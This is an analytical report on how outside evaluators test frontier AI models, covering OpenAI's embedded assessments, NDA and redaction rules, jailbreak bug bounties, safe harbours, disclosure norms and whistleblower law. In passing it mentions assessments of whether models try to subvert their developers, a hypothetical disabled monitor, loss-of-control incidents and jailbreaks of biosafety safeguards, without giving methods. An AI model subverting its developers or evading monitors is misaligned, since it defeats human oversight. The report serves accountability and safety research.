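METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR will see samples of checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and OpenAI's monitoring records. Within those limits, it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

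OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. According to Mother Jones, METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

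Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment in the later stages of training, and judge how good they are and what they leave out. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a significant limit, because OpenAI said that the first assessments would focus on models during training and internal use. Transluce may still be able to show that a test is weak by running it on a released model. But if the test fails only on a more capable internal model, the public won't see that result.

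Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, its work is closer to technical assistance than to an outside check, because OpenAI's researchers will use it to improve training.

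### How Apollo's terms work

Apollo published the most detailed terms of the four. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

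Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Several rules determine what can appear in them:

1. OpenAI decides what Apollo sees. It may withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as Mother Jones quoted from Apollo's announcement.
2. Apollo may talk to staff on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation.
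3. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
4. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
5. Apollo sets out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. It may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

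The fourth rule forbids OpenAI to use redaction merely to avoid embarrassment. This improves on the published research licence, which requires OpenAI's approval for any publication. But the rule will be hard to enforce, because nearly everything Apollo sees inside OpenAI is confidential, and OpenAI can usually cite confidentiality when it wants to remove an unfavourable fact. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is probably the stronger protection, since Apollo doesn't have to prove why OpenAI wanted the cut.

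Apollo can explain a redaction well because it has read what OpenAI removed. It can also tell readers that it did not see certain records, which OpenAI withheld under the first rule, but it can only guess whether they would have changed its conclusions.

### If OpenAI refuses an attestation

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for nine days while staff were using an unreleased model. This would weaken the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because the monitor would have missed any attempt made then.

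Apollo would naturally look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it finds one, it has established the fact independently and needs no attestation. But it may have only part of the records, and then it can't tell a broken monitor from an incomplete file. In that case it has to ask OpenAI. The reader of the final report would see one of the following:

| What happens | What the report can contain |
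|---|---|
| Apollo confirms the gap from the records | The gap, or an explanation of how a redaction affects the conclusion |
| OpenAI attests to the gap | The gap, unless OpenAI has it redacted |
| OpenAI declines to attest | The refusal, and how it limits Apollo's conclusions |
| Apollo decides not to ask | Nothing about the engineer's statement |

After a refusal, Apollo might write that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring, and that Apollo is therefore less confident in its conclusion about internal use. A reader would not learn about the nine days or know why OpenAI refused. The engineer may have been wrong, OpenAI may have been unable to check in time, or the statement may have been true and damaging. A more specific warning would be more useful, but the more exactly Apollo describes the effect on its conclusion, the closer it comes to publishing the fact itself.

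The rule has a sensible purpose. Employees can misremember, repeat rumours or know only part of a story, and a report full of unconfirmed remarks would be unfair to OpenAI and unreliable for readers. Asking for an attestation also makes the company look into the matter and commit itself in public. METR's questions had a similar effect in 2025, without a formal attestation, when they led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained its models. That case also shows that a developer can be sincerely mistaken about itself, so the reliability of an attested fact still depends on how well OpenAI checked it.

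Under Apollo's terms, an attestation can decide whether a fact is published, whereas in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's attestation about the transcripts only filled a gap in what the investigators could verify. OpenAI has a reason to confirm reassuring statements quickly and to hesitate over worrying ones. Readers can allow for this if Apollo reports every refusal to confirm a statement, but if it reports only the refusals it thinks important, the published facts may give too favourable a picture.

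The last row of the table may be the most important. When Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to something, OpenAI learns that somebody told Apollo about it. If only two or three people on the approved list work on the monitor, the company can easily guess who. Apollo may then have to choose between using the information and protecting the engineer who shared it. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, as NDTV reported, but these protect employees less if the evaluator later has to take their statements to the company.

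### The dismissals at OpenAI

This is a practical concern because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack, and the ostensible reason for their dismissal was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration.

One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for the outside investigators. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

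This account places the dismissals close to the disputes over evaluators, but it does not show what the three shared, with whom, or whether they had permission. Signing an NDA does not entitle an evaluator to every secret, and a company can have good reason to dismiss someone who ignores an agreement's limits. But the limits may have been unclear, or OpenAI may have enforced them more strictly than necessary.

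Whatever the truth, other employees now have reason to be careful. Mowshowitz expects the dismissals to discourage staff from sharing information with outside safety researchers. An engineer who isn't sure whether a fact is within an evaluator's agreed scope can avoid the risk by not mentioning it. Apollo would then have nothing to verify or ask OpenAI about, and could not warn readers of its report about the omission. Anthropic has told its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues who work on alignment risks, which should make them less likely to withhold information this way.

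### Is this "employee-like" access?

The three former employees saw OpenAI's announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to staff. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other, she said. She added that talking to employees helps evaluators find their "blind spots". Reading Slack could also help, since an evaluator may come across a problem there that nobody thought to mention.

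Mother Jones objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of assessors' teams and the staff they may interview, and that it gives assessors very different amounts of time and access. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies, but the restrictions the magazine describes largely match those in other accounts.

Mowshowitz's more basic complaint was that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. An assessor at OpenAI could evaluate a training run well and still have no mandate to find out whether managers overrode a safety rule. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR may publish findings about the company's practices.

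OpenAI answered that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

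The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, and a narrow assessment with good data may find more than a broad one without it. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Altman had promised two months earlier, when there were no standards either. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty and gave much wider access, though only to METR, which it already knew well.

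Some critics still thought the assessments were worth doing. Nathan Calvin found METR's scope at OpenAI extremely narrow, but he called the collaborations reasonable and good as a first step towards evaluations with better scope and permissions. Mowshowitz agreed, noting that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a longer assessment in early 2027 with access to more models. It would include information on how test results influence OpenAI's release decisions, which OpenAI did not list as a subject for any of the first assessments.

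## What can researchers publish if they have no contract?

Researchers who test a released model through an ordinary account have no duty of confidentiality to the developer and can publish without its approval. But like every customer, they accept the developer's terms of service, which include a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Safety tests often look like those uses, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model will help someone make a weapon has to ask it for that help.

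A developer that objects can close the researcher's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) identifies two American laws it could sue under. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's refusals, but OpenAI had already argued in a copyright case that the New York Times' research into its model amounted to hacking.

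The terms of service restrict testing, not publishing the results. Publishing is still risky, because a careful description of the method gives the developer a record of every prompt that broke the terms.

These researchers also see only the released product. If a dangerous question goes unanswered, the refusal may come from the model, a separate filter or the website's interface, and an outsider often can't tell which. The developer may also change the model during a study.

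### Seven developers in 2024

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. At least six of the seven companies banned kinds of testing, such as jailbreaking, that had already exposed flaws in AI models. Some had a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. But these promises mostly covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous.

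Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how common the suspensions were or whether some had a good reason. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

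According to the paper, uncertainty also affected researchers who kept their accounts. Some might choose milder tests, such as testing text rather than images, or show their results only to close contacts. This evidence comes from the authors' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out people who never started such research because they feared the consequences.

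### What have developers changed since then?

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer offering comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) then surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It did not cover Inflection, Meta, Midjourney or Cohere, and the 2024 findings on those four may no longer hold.

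Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in its websites and computer systems, and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic's public bug bounty rules (version of 7 May 2026) also exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but its promise not to sue applies to research that follows these policies, so someone who emails a jailbreak has no clear promise to rely on, though they may well be safe in practice.

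Anthropic also still decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta both reserved this discretion in 2024, and Longpre and colleagues thought that giving it up was the most important condition of a real legal safe harbour.

A researcher who finds a security flaw covered by the policies may not reveal even that it exists until Anthropic gives written permission. Anthropic says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but sets no deadline for allowing publication. Jailbreaks are outside the policies' scope, so a researcher who publishes one probably doesn't have to wait for permission. But they also lack the policies' protection, so what happens to them depends on how Anthropic chooses to enforce its usage policy.

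According to Longpre and colleagues' 2026 survey, Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three. Google directs reports about prohibited content to other channels. OpenAI has several reporting channels that may cover the same flaw. The survey found a route to public disclosure in the bounty programmes of all three companies, but not in OpenAI's separate form for reporting content. However, OpenAI has told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without approval if they test a released model independently.

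Many smaller companies have no rules for reporting flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Companies most consistently accepted reports about access to data, authorisation and model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it. They most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. This may be because a data leak is easier to define and fix than a false or harmful answer, but the policies also favour reports of flaws that threaten the companies' own property.

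### Lawsuits and suspensions

A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue the researcher, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend the researcher's account, or at least to restore it if it was suspended by mistake. A 2024 case shows why researchers need both.

Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the 2024 paper, found with Gary Marcus that the image generator Midjourney could closely reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and opening new accounts was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney also threatened in its terms to "come find You and collect that money" if a user knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money.

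A legal safe harbour alone would have removed the threat against Southen but not restored his account. If he had been given only a technical safe harbour, he could have kept testing, but Midjourney might have used each new image as further evidence against him.

Longpre and colleagues drafted two template promises for AI developers, one legal and one technical. Under the legal promise, the developer would treat good-faith research as authorised access and waive conflicting terms of service. Under the technical promise, it would run an appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It also could not restrict research for going against the company's interests. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and avoid damaging the service.

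One objection to a safe harbour is that attackers could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that it would protect people only if they could later show that they had followed the rules. This works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a developer that sees someone extracting instructions for a pathogen can't wait to find out why. The developer could suspend the account at once and restore it quickly if the person gives a valid explanation, or universities and nonprofits could vet researchers in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* also rejects blanket immunity, but notes that developers could promise a safe harbour without waiting for legislation.

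No company can promise immunity from criminal law. Generating some kinds of images, most importantly child sexual abuse material, is a crime even as part of a test. Of the 12 reporting systems in the 2026 survey, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on handling this material.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. CyberScoop reported that the safe harbour builds on a 2022 policy under which the US Justice Department does not charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report researchers for good-faith AI research, and grants them a limited exemption from its terms of service. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will state that the researcher acted in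 good faith.

The statement covers tests for any "unintended outcome", which is much broader than traditional security research and would include many jailbreaks. But it applies only to findings the researcher reports to the company, and it gives no right to publish them. It also doesn't expressly protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A researcher could argue that a company can't exempt a test from its terms and then suspend someone for running it, but an explicit promise not to suspend accounts would be safer.

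It is also unclear whether any major AI developer has adopted the safe harbour statement. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the safe harbour, though it listed Anthropic among its customers. The AI safe harbour field is empty in the record of Anthropic's bounty policy from May 2026.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws and gives them explicit permission to attack a model, but it may require an NDA. Participants therefore fall between ordinary customers and contracted testers.

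Such programmes are fairly new for AI safety. In August 2024 Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. OpenAI and Anthropic now run ongoing programmes for jailbreaks that could reveal dangerous biological information:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
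|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants |
| What earns the top reward | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | A new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| NDA | Required | Required |
| What participants may say | Nothing about prompts, answers, findings or correspondence, under the GPT-5.5 rules | That the programme exists and that they take part in it |
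| Publication after a repair | No right announced | Only with Anthropic's express consent |

OpenAI's bounty has required an NDA since it began. The terms for the first round, in July 2025, and for the GPT-5 round that August contained the same sentence on this as the GPT-5.5 terms. Both 2025 rounds offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. In July 2026 OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward, but kept the NDA.

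Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) restricts disclosure more explicitly. Participants may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without consent. They may not reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use and publish everything participants submit, indefinitely.

Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, and publishing the test questions would help people prepare an attack on the subjects they cover. Even after a company fixes the jailbreak, a slightly altered version might still work, or the original might work on another company's model.

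But these reasons apply mainly to the prompt. They don't explain why a participant can't say, a year after the repair, that a jailbreak existed and how long the developer took to fix it.

Joining a bounty programme can therefore leave a researcher less free to publish. Suppose two people discover the same jailbreak in a released model, one with an ordinary account and the other as a participant in Anthropic's programme. The first can publish it at the risk of losing the account, while the second may earn $35,000 but needs Anthropic's permission to mention it. Anthropic's published rules don't make clear what happens if participants find a jailbreak outside the programme, using their own accounts. Anyone who also wants to publish independent work would do well to ask about this before signing.

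### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is a well-established compromise in software security between publishing a flaw immediately and never publishing it. A researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the company a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes. The usual period is 90 days, according to Longpre and colleagues' 2024 paper. The deadline gives the company time to protect its customers and a reason to hurry.

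Under Anthropic's policy for security flaws, researchers still report privately, but they must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation, rather than a fixed period, before they publish. This may help when a flaw is difficult to repair, but it removes the pressure of a deadline. The biological bounties are more restrictive, because their published rules don't provide for any publication date.

The 90-day approach also fits AI models badly. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned in training, which no single line produces. If the developer trains the model to refuse one phrasing, another may still work, and adding a filter may also block legitimate questions. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't fix the copies that people already have.

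The two sides may disagree about whether a flaw is serious enough to fix. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, after someone reported a way around the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and concluded that the technique had not exposed any unique ability. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the comparison is relevant because blocking an answer in one model does little good if others provide it.

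Anthropic said afterwards that no agreed framework existed for describing a jailbreak's severity. It is working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz (2026) reported that they plan to score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to weaponise and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. An agreed scale could help researchers decide what to publish, for instance by letting them publish minor jailbreaks early. But a scale written by developers might reflect their view of which flaws are minor.

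If there is no fix by the deadline, a researcher can still publish part of the finding. The paper could describe the type of flaw, the models tested and the success rate, but leave out the working prompt. Readers would learn that the safeguard is unreliable without learning how to defeat it, but other researchers would find the result harder to reproduce.

### Flaws that affect several developers

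Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. Anthropic asks researchers who find a security flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately, and promises never to restrict what the researchers say about similar flaws in other companies' services. The promise is useful, but describing a flaw in one company's model may show attackers how to exploit the same flaw in another's.

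Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that exploits a flaw in four developers' models. If the researcher publishes when the first developer fixes its model, a week later, the other three developers' customers are exposed. If the researcher waits for everyone, publication is delayed until the slowest developer finishes. A fixed deadline for all four would solve this, but only if they all learn of the flaw at the start.

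Longpre and colleagues' 2026 survey found that many AI researchers were unaware of existing reporting channels, and that companies receiving a report do not share it by default. Only eight of the 12 reporting systems coordinated with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields, while the form from MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53. Developers need details such as the model's version and how the researcher accessed it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

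The survey's authors built FLARE-AI to deal with this, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. A researcher fills in one form and can send the resulting report to several developers and incident databases, or download it and send it privately. The project builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with the same lead author, which the survey cites for the view that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar system in which organisations subscribe to labels, so that Meta, for example, could receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3".

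Such a system would help developers learn about shared flaws at the same time, but FLARE-AI does not publish reports or determine when researchers may publish them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends combining shared reporting with rules of engagement and a safe harbour. Without the safe harbour, a researcher who sends one report to four developers also tells each of them that he or she may have broken its terms.

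### Does deeper access have to cost the right to publish?

The most private information does usually come with the most restrictions, but several arrangements don't fit this pattern.

Models that anyone can download give researchers deep access without an NDA. Researchers can study such a model's internal calculations, retrain it and publish the results, and nobody can end their tests by closing an account. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that this access made Meta's Llama models popular with researchers. However, the Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation. Downloading a model also doesn't reveal how the developer trained it or uses it internally.

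Developers can also make closed models slightly more open to researchers who have no tester's contract. In 2024, for example, OpenAI let ordinary customers see the probabilities of GPT-4's five most likely next words as well as its final answer.

The bounties show that an NDA doesn't always come with deeper access. Participants in Anthropic's programme get free use of a copy that matches the model and filters already available to the public. They also receive the test questions, but may see no more of the model than a paying customer does. In one earlier round, Anthropic gave participants safeguards it had not yet released, which is a much better reason for confidentiality. METR's embedded team at Anthropic, by contrast, has access to internal systems and the right to publish its findings without a veto.

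Someone other than the developer could also decide who gets access. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme that provides computing resources, could approve researchers and take responsibility for misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. With an intermediary, researchers would have less reason to fear losing access over a critical paper. However, the developer might choose only a few friendly partners, or shut out the more critical ones.

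Developers can widen access to released models without controlling what researchers publish. Some confidentiality is hard to avoid for unreleased models and internal records, but the terms the two sides negotiate determine how much control the developer has over publication.

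## What do laws allow or require testers to disclose?

Laws in the United States and the European Union give some protection to people who report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, even if they have signed an NDA. Other laws require developers to let outsiders check their safety work, or to publish some information about the outcome.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect confidential reports to officials rather than publication. The official may investigate, do nothing, or keep the matter secret. An evaluator may therefore be free to tell a state attorney general that a developer has misled the public, but still be barred from publishing that claim.

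### The immunity for trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets American companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court, but it also protects some people who disclose them. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* exempts individuals from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to an attorney or a federal, state or local government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal, which the public can't read, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American legislation.

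The immunity covers any individual, so outside testers qualify as well as employees. Employers must also include notice of the immunity in contracts about confidential information, and PolicyRisk notes that contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose. An employer that leaves out the notice cannot collect punitive damages or lawyers' fees under the Act from anyone it failed to notify. OpenAI's published excerpts contain no such notice, but it could easily be elsewhere in the contracts.

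The word "individual" leaves some doubt about whether organisations have immunity. A METR researcher who personally reports a suspected violation has a good claim to it, but if METR sends the report in its own name, a developer could argue that a nonprofit corporation is not an individual.

Courts have begun to apply the immunity. Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes the case of a dismissed manager who had passed company secrets to her own attorney. Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* reports that a court has also applied it where the company sued under state law. An evaluator can therefore show a lawyer evidence of a suspected violation. It is less clear whether the immunity covers sharing secrets with a lawyer to get general advice on what the evaluator may publish, since the secrets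 must be shared to report or investigate a violation.

The biggest gap is that the immunity covers only liability under trade secret law, so a developer could still sue a tester for breach of contract under the NDA. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported illegal conduct to the authorities, but the tester would depend on a judge's view of public policy rather than on a statute. OpenAI's time-limit clause may not help either, because it permits disclosures that a law requires, and the immunity allows a report without requiring one.

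The tester also needs to suspect a violation of law. If an evaluator finds that a model is dangerously good at designing toxins, the developer may still not have broken any law by building it.

### Reports to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets. Its Rule 21F-17, set out in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The main exception protects communications between lawyers and their clients.

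Mondaq's *SEC and CFTC Step Up Enforcement of Whistleblower Protection in Confidentiality Agreements* describes a case in which a company put confidentiality terms into a share purchase agreement with outside investors. Judge Victor Marrero held that the whistleblower protection rule covers "any individual", not just employees. His reasoning would fit AI evaluators well, although one district judge's ruling about investors doesn't settle the matter for them.

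This rule protects a tester with an NDA more strongly than the trade secret immunity does, because it prohibits the developer from using the contract against them. But it is much narrower, covering only reports of possible securities violations, such as misleading investors. These can include violations by a company that isn't on a stock exchange, since American law also prohibits fraud in private sales of shares. If a developer raised money by claiming that its model had passed outside safety tests when it had failed them, an evaluator could report this to the SEC. If the developer never mentioned the tests to investors, a violation would be harder to show.

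### The European Union protects contractors

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers people in the private and public sectors who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. It expressly includes the self-employed and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, so an evaluator's staff would usually qualify. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the directive to breaches of that Act.

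A tester can report a suspected breach to the company or to an outside authority. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that authority is the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office opened an encrypted channel for whistleblowers in November 2025.

Unlike the American immunity, the directive also covers liability for breaking an NDA. People are not liable for a disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach, even if it contained trade secrets, and a contract cannot waive this protection. However, the directive works through each member state's national law. An evaluator in California whose NDA is governed by California law can't count on an American court to apply it.

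The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, which the American rules described here do not. A person may go public if they reported to an authority and it did not take appropriate action in time, usually three months and at most six. They may go public without waiting if they have good reason to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. These protections are a last resort for exposing a breach of the law, so an evaluator couldn't use them to publish an ordinary test result just because the developer was slow to approve it.

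### State AI laws protect employees

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to combine safety duties for the largest AI developers with whistleblower protection. The protection applies only to "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not apply to contractors or outside evaluators.

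Covered employees may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A developer may not use a contract to prevent such a report, and may not retaliate against an employee for making one. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees.

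An embedded evaluator may do the same work as a covered employee yet have none of these rights. Evaluators are also not among the people to whom employees may report, so SB 53 protects an engineer who tells the attorney general about a dangerous failure in monitoring, but not one who tells METR. After OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff, this difference may affect what employees are willing to tell evaluators.

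Illinois copied much of this wording in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definition of a covered employee and adds the state's emergency management agency to the possible recipients of reports. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations, which helps employees outside safety work.

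A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly defined employees more broadly, to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who assess the risk of critical harm. That definition would probably have covered many individual testers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

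### If a system card misstates a result

Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco tests an unreleased model under an NDA like OpenAI's. The model gives a novice useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 30 of 100 attempts with its safety filters off, and in none with them on. The developer then releases the model and states in the system card that outside testers found no meaningful help for novices. The statement is accurate for the filtered product, but a reader could easily conclude that the model lacks the ability.

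The evaluator's easiest step is to ask the developer for a correction, which needs no legal exception because the developer already has the results. OpenAI says it lets evaluators check the facts in its summaries before release, so the dispute might come up before the card is published.

If the developer refuses, the evaluator can't publish the missing number, because it came from an unreleased version of the model and is confidential under the contract. Even saying that the card is wrong would hint at the number. Repeating the test on the released model won't help, because an ordinary account has the filters on.

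A member of the evaluator's staff can take the evidence to a lawyer and then report it confidentially to the California attorney general. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The developer would probably answer that it was describing the product as customers use it, and SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The staff member doesn't have to disprove that defense before reporting, because the trade secret immunity covers reports of a *suspected* violation, though it doesn't rule out a claim for breach of the NDA.

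Whether other authorities are relevant depends on further facts. The SEC would be relevant if the developer had used the claim to sell shares. The European AI Office would be relevant if the developer offered the model in the EU and gave the Office the same misleading account. If the evaluator only thinks the card should have given more weight to its findings, it probably has nothing to report to any of them.

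The developer could respond by never inviting the evaluator back. The anti-retaliation rules in SB 53 don't apply, because the evaluator's staff are not the developer's employees. The EU directive, by contrast, prohibits cancelling a contract for services in retaliation, and it also protects the organisation a whistleblower works for. But even where the directive applies, an evaluator would struggle to prove that a developer chose someone else for the next model because of a report.

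Even if the attorney general investigated, readers of the system card would not learn of the dispute unless the state sued, announced its findings, or persuaded the developer to correct the card. Meanwhile, the evaluator would still be bound by confidentiality.

### Mandatory and voluntary assessments

A law could avoid this problem by requiring the developer to publish an outside assessor's findings. Of the measures below, Illinois's comes closest, but its requirement does not begin until 2028.

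| Measure | Who chooses the assessor | Who receives the full report | What the public sees | What the developer or assessor may redact | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer | AI Office receives the developer's model report; evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows | A summary of the model report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
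| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer; the state receives a redacted copy | A summary and the redacted audit report, within 30 days | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break the law | Act: January 2027; audits: January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | No recipient prescribed by SB 813 | No audit report required by SB 813; state criteria for designated assessors | In assessors' annual reports, much the same grounds as in Illinois | SB 813: January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
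| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit report | The developer's own account of how it uses third parties | Much the same grounds as in Illinois | January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developer, for the compliance audit | For licensed assessments, apparently the Commerce Department; state attorneys general may opt in | The developer's safety framework; regulations would set procedures for publishing reports | Redactions allowed with reasons; regulations would set the standards | Not law; in committee in September 2026 |

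### The EU code of practice

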